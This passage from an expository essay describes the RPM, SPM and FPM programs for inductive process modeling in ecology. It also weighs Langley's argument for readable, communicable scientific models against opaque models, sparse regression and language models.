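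RPM's speed depends on having measurements of every variable and rate formulas with no unknown parameters. If nobody had counted Nasutum, RPM could not multiply the two populations to get the rate of predation, which the regression needs. An unknown parameter inside a formula causes the same problem. For instance, RPM can't calculate the nutrient limit N/(N + k) without a value for k.

The three-species test met both conditions, so it compares the programs on a problem that suits RPM. RPM could not be used for the Ross Sea model described earlier, because zooplankton, detritus and iron are unmeasured and growth depends on nutrient limits of this form. Langley and Arvay proposed to relax the second condition by allowing one parameter in each rate formula and adjusting it gradually, with a regression after each adjustment. This would bring back some of the repeated fitting that RPM had removed,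 but not the simulations.

### SPM: several equations for each variable

RPM also can't go back once it has chosen an equation for a variable, a weakness that extra data would not necessarily cure. If two equations fit about equally well and RPM picks the wrong one, the processes in that equation carry over into the rest of the model. Langley and Arvay found this a particular danger when the measured curves are fairly flat, because several equations then have similar scores.

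Arvay and Langley's SPM (2016) finds several acceptable equations for each variable before choosing any. It then looks for a set of equations, one per variable, whose processes agree, as Langley and Arvay describe in *Flexible Model Induction through Heuristic Process Discovery* (2017). If an equation for the prey includes predation by a certain species, the equation chosen for that species must include that predation too. SPM adds one equation at a time and backs up when no equation for the next variable is consistent with those already chosen.

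Trying every combination of terms would be too slow when there are hundreds of process instances, so SPM works from random samples of them. In the 2017 experiments it drew 5,000 samples of ten processes each and kept up to ten equations per variable. Because the sampling is random, the program occasionally misses a model that it would find on another run.

SPM was much more likely to find consistent models in fields such as chemistry, where many equations predict each substance well but only a few sets of them fit together. It also reconstructed a synthetic aquatic ecosystem with phytoplankton, zooplankton, nitrogen, iron and detritus. These are nearly the same five variables as in the Ross Sea model, but here the program had data for all of them.

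### FPM: when the library lacks a process

All these programs fail if the library lacks a process that the system needs. FPM, which Langley and Arvay introduced in 2017, can build new generic processes by combining a conceptual relation with a template for a rate formula, such as a product or a ratio. The relation, such as "one organism preys on another", specifies what the process consumes and produces. For predation, the product template gives the familiar form, and the ratio template gives two more, predators divided by prey and prey divided by predators.

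FPM first runs SPM with the existing library. If that fails, it finds the variable where the search got stuck after making the most progress, and adds only those new process instances that involve this variable. With ten organisms, for example, there are 90 ways to choose a predator and its prey, but only 18 involve any given organism. If the additions lead to a more complete model, FPM keeps the processes that helped and repeats the procedure for the next variable where the search gets stuck.

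Langley and Arvay tested this by removing processes from libraries that were known to work. Without any predation process, FPM still found the correct form of model for Nasutum and Aurelia. Its coefficients were all about twice as large as those RPM had found, as they would be if the unit of time were twice as long. The balance between the species hardly changed, with the steady number of prey at about 238 in the new equations and 237.5 in RPM's. For the synthetic aquatic ecosystem, the researchers withheld two of the five generic processes. FPM got stuck first on zooplankton and then on nitrogen, but it recovered the original structure.

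They also compared FPM with a simpler program that adds every possible new process at once. The simpler program was faster with few rate templates, because FPM makes several passes. With eight or ten templates, however, the simpler program produced so many irrelevant candidates that it could no longer find a complete model, while FPM still could. FPM also added a process it built for one task to the library, which made a later task easier.

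FPM builds new processes by combining parts that a person has supplied, so it can find an unfamiliar formula for predation but can't discover a kind of interaction that nobody has listed. It also has little basis for judging whether a new formula makes sense. In one test, the synthetic data came from a model in which the rate of one predation process was the number of prey divided by the number of predators. Under this formula, total predation decreases as predators become more numerous, which would be odd in most ecosystems. FPM recovered the formula correctly, but it would accept the same formula from real data if the fit were good enough and the signs were right.

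### Limits that remain in 2026

Langley reviewed this work in the 2026 chapter *Computational Discovery of Quantitative Process Models*. According to the overview of contributions after the volume's *Preface*, he names unobserved variables and the discovery of new processes among the main challenges still open. FPM had taken a first step toward discovering new processes nine years earlier. IPM could handle unobserved variables, slowly and with some ambiguity, by simulating the whole model, but the faster programs could not. The older method may still be the only one that applies when an ecologist can measure phytoplankton from a satellite but not the animals that eat it.

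Langley also wants to connect model building with experiments. The programs described here work from a fixed set of measurements and have no way to obtain more. A well-chosen experiment may answer questions that more computing can't. For instance, researchers could grow the prey, Aurelia, without its predator, Nasutum, and measure its growth directly. The program would then no longer have to use regression to separate growth from predation.

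The last challenges on Langley's list are systems that vary across space as well as time, and systems with processes at several scales. Currents carry plankton around the sea, so the population at one point depends on what happens elsewhere. ProBMoT's compartments can represent a few well-mixed regions, such as the two layers of a lake, but modeling a continuous current would require equations that also describe change across space, and measurements at each additional location.

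## The argument for models that scientists can read, and the objections to it

Inductive process modeling builds models from named processes, which has three drawbacks. Somebody has to write the library of processes, the search is either slow or dependent on complete data, and the rules that exclude nonsensical models sometimes make the best model less accurate. Langley thinks the approach is worth these drawbacks because of his view of what scientific results are for, which he has defended since at least 2001.

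### From the Stanford symposium to 2026

In March 2001 Langley organised a two-day symposium at Stanford University. Dzeroski and Langley (2001), in *Computational Discovery of Communicable Knowledge*, report that its fifteen speakers focused more on discovery tasks and the resulting knowledge than on algorithms. The speakers' methods varied widely, but they all wanted results in the notations that scientists and engineers use among themselves.

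Džeroski and Todorovski (2007) later collected many of the symposium's papers in a book, *Computational Discovery of Scientific Knowledge*, and contrasted this work with data mining, the search for patterns in large data sets. Data miners often state their results in forms developed by computer scientists, such as decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of questions, or Bayesian networks, which show how the probability of one thing depends on others. The editors granted that such models can be highly accurate, but thought them hard to communicate because scientists don't know the terms. They still called the two approaches complementary.

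In the book's opening chapter, Langley and his co-authors decline to define "communicable". They say only that a result is more communicable if it uses an established notation and connects with concepts that most researchers in the field know. A result can do one without the other. If a program makes up the variables in an equation, the notation is still familiar, but a biologist may have no idea what the equation is about.

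People used the word "communicable" loosely. In another chapter of the same book, Takashi Washio and Hiroshi Motoda list six criteria for communicable laws, including generality, parsimony and soundness (no observation within the law's scope contradicts it). They reject the Dittus-Boelter equation, which engineers use for heat transfer in pipes, because it holds only for a limited range of flows and liquids. Engineers can read that equation easily, but Washio and Motoda use their criteria to decide what deserves to be called a law, not whether a colleague can understand it.

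Langley also wrote about the direction of his wider field in a 2011 editorial, *The changing science of machine learning*. By 2024 he was making the point about notation more strongly, saying that the most important distinction between scientific discovery and data mining is that discovery produces results in established scientific formalisms, such as reaction pathways in chemistry or differential equations in physics.

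This test is stricter than transparency. Suppose a decision tree predicts an algal bloom whenever phosphate and water temperature both exceed set thresholds. Anyone can follow it by hand, but it still fails Langley's test if ecologists don't state their theories as decision trees. A footnote in the 2024 paper contains a small concession that data-mining methods can sometimes aid discovery, since many qualitative laws can be written as rules.

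The 2026 volume that Langley co-edited has a looser standard than his own. Its preface states that predictive accuracy is not enough, which is also his view, but Džeroski's closing chapter uses decision trees and sets of rules as central examples of explainable machine learning.

### The reasons for it

Langley's main premise is that scientists have to explain what they find to other people, who will check it, argue with it and build on it. A model that nobody can state in a journal article doesn't allow this, however well it predicts. The premise is hard to dispute as a description of most science, but it leaves open how much accuracy a field should give up for a model that scientists can communicate. The answer surely depends on what the model is for.

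He also argues that when data are scarce, a program needs existing knowledge to narrow its search. *Introduction* (Lavrač, Motoda and colleagues, 2004), which Langley co-wrote, gives two examples of such scarcity. In an ecosystem project, satellite images supplied some 14,000 observations of a few variables, but the researchers had only 303 data points for other variables they needed. In a study of gene regulation, each sample gave readings for thousands of genes, but there were only 20 samples, spread over five time steps.

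That is a good argument for using knowledge, but it doesn't by itself justify familiar notation. One could build the fact that predators reduce their prey into a neural network and still be unable to read the network. Familiar notation has a practical advantage, because scientists' knowledge is already written in it and a program that uses it can start from an existing model and return a changed version.

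This leads to the third premise, that people can criticise and revise a model if they can read its parts. Kazumi Saito and Langley give a good example in Džeroski and Todorovski's book. They worked on part of CASA, an ecosystem model that estimates how much carbon plants produce. One of its equations gives the efficiency with which plants use light:

E = 0.56 × T1 × T2 × W

Here 0.56 is the maximum efficiency. T1 and T2 represent stress from temperature, W represents stress from lack of water, and each lowers the efficiency when it is below one. Saito and Langley had a program give each stress factor an exponent and search for the values that best fitted the data. The exponents came out as 0 for T1, 0.03 for T2 and 0 for W. Any positive number to the power of 0 is 1, so T1 and W dropped out. T2 hardly mattered, since with an exponent of 0.03 even a stress factor of 0.5 lowers the efficiency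 by only about 2 percent. The revised model's error on data held back from fitting was almost 5 percent lower than the original model's.

An ecologist who reads this will ask how plants could be unaffected by drought. Saito and Langley suggest that the satellite measure of vegetation used elsewhere in the model may already reflect dry or cold conditions, so the stress factors would count them twice. Nobody could have had this discussion about a change to a few thousand network weights. The program did use a neural network to fit the numbers, but the result went back into the ecologists' equation.

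### Familiar to whom?

Scientific notations differ from field to field, so a model that scientists in one field can read easily may be hard to read in another. In *A Web-Based Environment for Explanatory Biological Modeling*, Langley and Hunt (2012) doubt that formalisms such as differential equations and Bayesian networks suit traditional biological thinking. They say that most biologists prefer diagrams, and that most biological accounts are qualitative because the precise numbers aren't known. On this view, a process model of a cell could be unfamiliar to many of the biologists it is meant for, even if they recognize the names of its processes.

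Langley and Hunt therefore built a different kind of program for the biology of aging. A user enters hypotheses such as "oxidized protein increases with reactive oxygen species", and the program draws them as arrows between quantities. To predict how one quantity affects another, it follows the arrows from the first to the second and counts those that stand for a decrease. If the count is even, it predicts that the second quantity rises with the first, and if the count is odd, that the second falls as the first rises. If two paths lead to opposite predictions, the program reports a contradiction unless the user has said which path dominates.

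A notation can also become familiar. Differential equations were once new to ecology, and Lotka and Volterra's equations are now standard there. Decision trees came from computer science, but they would probably stop seeming foreign to medicine if doctors used them for years. Langley's test measures what a field can absorb now. That is a sensible concern for a toolmaker, but a weaker reason to think one notation is better for science than another.

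### Do scientists understand these models better?

The most detailed evidence comes from a collaboration between two computer scientists, Mark Schwabacher and Langley, and three Earth scientists, which they describe in Džeroski and Todorovski's book. They wanted to predict how green the land looks from space, using temperature, rainfall and moisture. One of the Earth scientists, Christopher Potter, had already published a model with one linear equation for warmer places and another for cooler places. The team chose Cubist, a commercial program, because it produces models of the same general form. Each of its rules gives a condition and a linear equation to use where that condition holds.

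| Model | Number of rules | Correlation with measured greenness |
|---|---|---|
| Potter's published model | 2 | 0.86 |
| Cubist, default setting | 41 | 0.91 |
| Cubist, broader rules | 7 | 0.89 |
| Cubist, broadest pair | 2 | 0.85 |

The Earth scientists were pleased with the correlation of 0.91 but couldn't make sense of the 41 rules, some of which were clearly wrong. Potter had used the notation himself, so a familiar notation was not enough to make the rules understandable. The team then required each rule to cover at least a tenth of the data, which cut the number of rules to seven and lowered the correlation by only 0.02.

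Even then, one rule puzzled the team because it applied to places that scored high for both cold and warmth, which sounded impossible. They understood it only after they mapped where each rule applied and saw that this one covered the northern forests, where winters are cold and summers fairly warm.

The same project turned up an error in the data. A model built from 1984 measurements predicted the 1985 measurements badly, and a plot showed that all the predictions were off in the same direction. Nobody had applied a recalibration to the 1983 and 1984 data. The find was useful but owed little to readable rules, because comparing any model's predictions with the next year's measurements would have revealed the same shift.

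All of this concerns three Earth scientists on the team. It is good evidence that shorter models and maps help, but it doesn't compare a familiar notation with an unfamiliar one. Lavrač and colleagues call familiar notation a minimum requirement, and say that a model must also make sense to the expert. They cite a 2001 study by Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, who found that doctors more readily accepted computer-generated rules that fitted what they already believed, for example that Alzheimer's disease is more likely in older patients. If a doctor accepts a rule for that reason, it doesn't show that the doctor understood it.

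Langley's group also built tools for working scientists. *An interactive environment for the modeling and discovery of scientific knowledge* (Bridewell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2006) presented Prometheus, the environment where users decide which parts of a process model the program may change. In 2024, Langley wrote that Prometheus and three interactive systems built by other researchers all benefited from modular, interpretable notations, but the paper gives no measurements to support this.

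Langley and Hunt tried out their program for reasoning about aging with John Furber, who had drawn a large diagram of the processes involved. They converted two parts of the diagram, with 23 hypotheses in all, and running the program on these exposed some mistakes in the conversion and a few ambiguities in the original. So although Furber and other biologists could read the notation, its readers had missed problems that automated reasoning revealed. Langley and Hunt expected the program to help other biologists, but they did not test this.

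In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could give ecologists the same model as a list of processes, as bare equations and as a decision tree with similar predictions, plant an error in each version, and see who finds it. Neither the greenness project nor the aging project did anything like this.

### A readable model can be wrong

Very different models can fit the same data, so a clear explanation may describe something that didn't happen. Familiar names could make this worse, because readers may be less inclined to question a term labeled "predation."

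In the carbon model that Saito and Langley worked on, the factor T2 depends on how far the temperature is from the plants' optimum. In the ecologists' version, T2 is highest near the optimum and falls on both sides. When the program could change only this formula, the new curve fell steadily across the temperature range. Saito and Langley thought this counterintuitive, and took it as a sign that the kind of stress T2 represents has little influence. But when the program could revise other parts of the model as well, the curve returned to nearly its original shape, with an even sharper fall on each side. The revised model as a whole also had a lower error.

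Both versions were readable, but an ecologist would have drawn opposite conclusions from them. They differed in how much of the model the program was free to change, and the finished equations don't show that choice.

The best reply is that with readable models, people can at least see what they disagree about. Two ecologists with these curves could find out which curve is right by growing plants well away from their optimum temperature. With two neural networks that fit equally well, they would first have to work out where the networks differ. This reply seems right to me only where experiments are possible, and for a whole ecosystem they often aren't.

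### A library can confine discovery to what people already believe

A program that builds models from recognised processes can't find a process that nobody has recognised. Even FPM, which builds new processes, needs a person to supply the parts.

However, a model built from familiar parts can still be new. Lavrač and colleagues describe MECHEM, a program by Raúl Valdés-Pérez that searches for reaction pathways, the sequences of steps by which one set of chemicals turns into another. It found a new explanation of how ethane reacts with hydrogen to form methane, a problem chemists had thought was largely solved. The pathway was written in chemists' ordinary notation and was published in the chemical literature. There were too many possible pathways for people to have considered them all.

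Readable results can also contradict experts. The same paper describes a printing company that used machine learning to find rules for preventing grooves in its printing cylinders. One rule went against the advice of a consultant the company had hired, and the rule proved correct. These examples show that much can be discovered with known ingredients, but they don't address cases where the discovery is a new ingredient.

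### Opaque models can predict better

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, is the obvious example. Biologists use its predictions all the time, though none of them can read the neural network behind it. Langley compares it with DENDRAL, an early program that worked out the structure of organic molecules, and says that the two combine similar facets of discovery.

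He can say this consistently because his test applies to results. AlphaFold's result is a protein structure, which biologists already know how to read and discuss. But AlphaFold stores what it has learned about the general relation between a protein's sequence and its shape in its network, which biologists can't read in the same way. By contrast, DENDRAL's companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, learned rules for how molecules break apart that chemists could read.

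Langley makes a similar allowance for neural networks that classify images. He treats them as measuring devices whose outputs can be used to test a theory. For instance, a network might count the plankton in thousands of photographs, and a process model might explain why the counts rise and fall. Few scientists understand every part of their instruments, so this is reasonable as long as somebody checks the network's counts. If the network tends to miss small animals when the water is cloudy, the process model may treat a drop in the counts caused by cloudy water as a drop in the plankton population.

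People who need only a forecast, such as where a storm will be in three days, have little reason to prefer a readable model that is less accurate. Langley's argument is stronger when someone wants to know what would happen if part of the system changed.

### Other methods produce equations without a library

Sparse regression poses a particular challenge to inductive process modeling because it produces differential equations without needing a library of processes. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced a well-known version in 2016. The user supplies measurements and a list of possible terms, such as A, N, A² and NA. The program estimates how fast each variable is changing, then uses regression to find a combination of terms that matches those rates while setting most of the coefficients to zero. Symbolic regression searches more freely, by building and altering whole formulas. One such program,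 Schmidt and Lipson's Eureqa (2009), uses a search method modeled on evolution.

Langley includes both methods in his history of equation discovery, and their results meet his 2024 criterion on notation. Any reason to choose process modeling over sparse regression therefore has to come from his demand for explanation instead.

RPM can differ little from sparse regression. Both estimate rates of change and fit them by regression, and for Nasutum and Aurelia sparse regression might well return the same two equations. But RPM requires predation to appear in both equations with the right signs, while ordinary sparse regression treats each equation separately and could include predation in only one. An ecologist could add that requirement by hand, along with the names, but would then be starting to write a library.

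Sparse regression has the advantage in a field with no agreed list of processes, because inductive process modeling needs such a list to build its library. The equations that sparse regression finds might also help scientists identify the processes.

### Somebody has to pose the problem

All these programs search a space of candidates that a person has defined. Before the search begins, someone has already decided whether the system is worth modelling, which quantities to measure and what would count as an answer. One can reasonably object that this leaves the harder part of discovery to people. Langley lists problem formulation among the topics that his 2024 account leaves out.

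Langley has a partial answer. Some programs create new variables as they search. The program Bacon, for example, arrived at specific heat and the index of refraction while looking for numerical laws. Langley also proposes linking programs in the order that sciences have tended to develop. The first would sort things into kinds, the second would find laws about those kinds, and the third would build models that explain the laws, with each stage supplying the terms for the next. Such a system would take over some of the work that people now do before a search, but someone would still have to choose what to study, such as a lake, and say why it matters.

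### Language models

A language model can write differential equations, name the process behind each term and explain its choices in ordinary prose, which easily satisfies the demand for familiar notation. Langley mentions the excitement about generative AI in 2024 only to note that the search spaces in his own tradition are generative too.

Readers still may not be able to trust the names. Without a library to restrict the label "predation", a language model can attach it to any term, and its explanation may sound just as convincing when the term is wrong. One remedy is to have the language model propose structures and a program like RPM check the signs, make sure each process appears in every equation it affects, and fit the result to data.

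Language models could also help with writing the library, which is among the most laborious parts of the method. The preface to the 2026 volume mentions knowledge acquisition as one of their possible uses in science. An expert would still need to check the entries, including the limits on parameters, which were probably too tight in HIPM's library for Nasutum and Aurelia.
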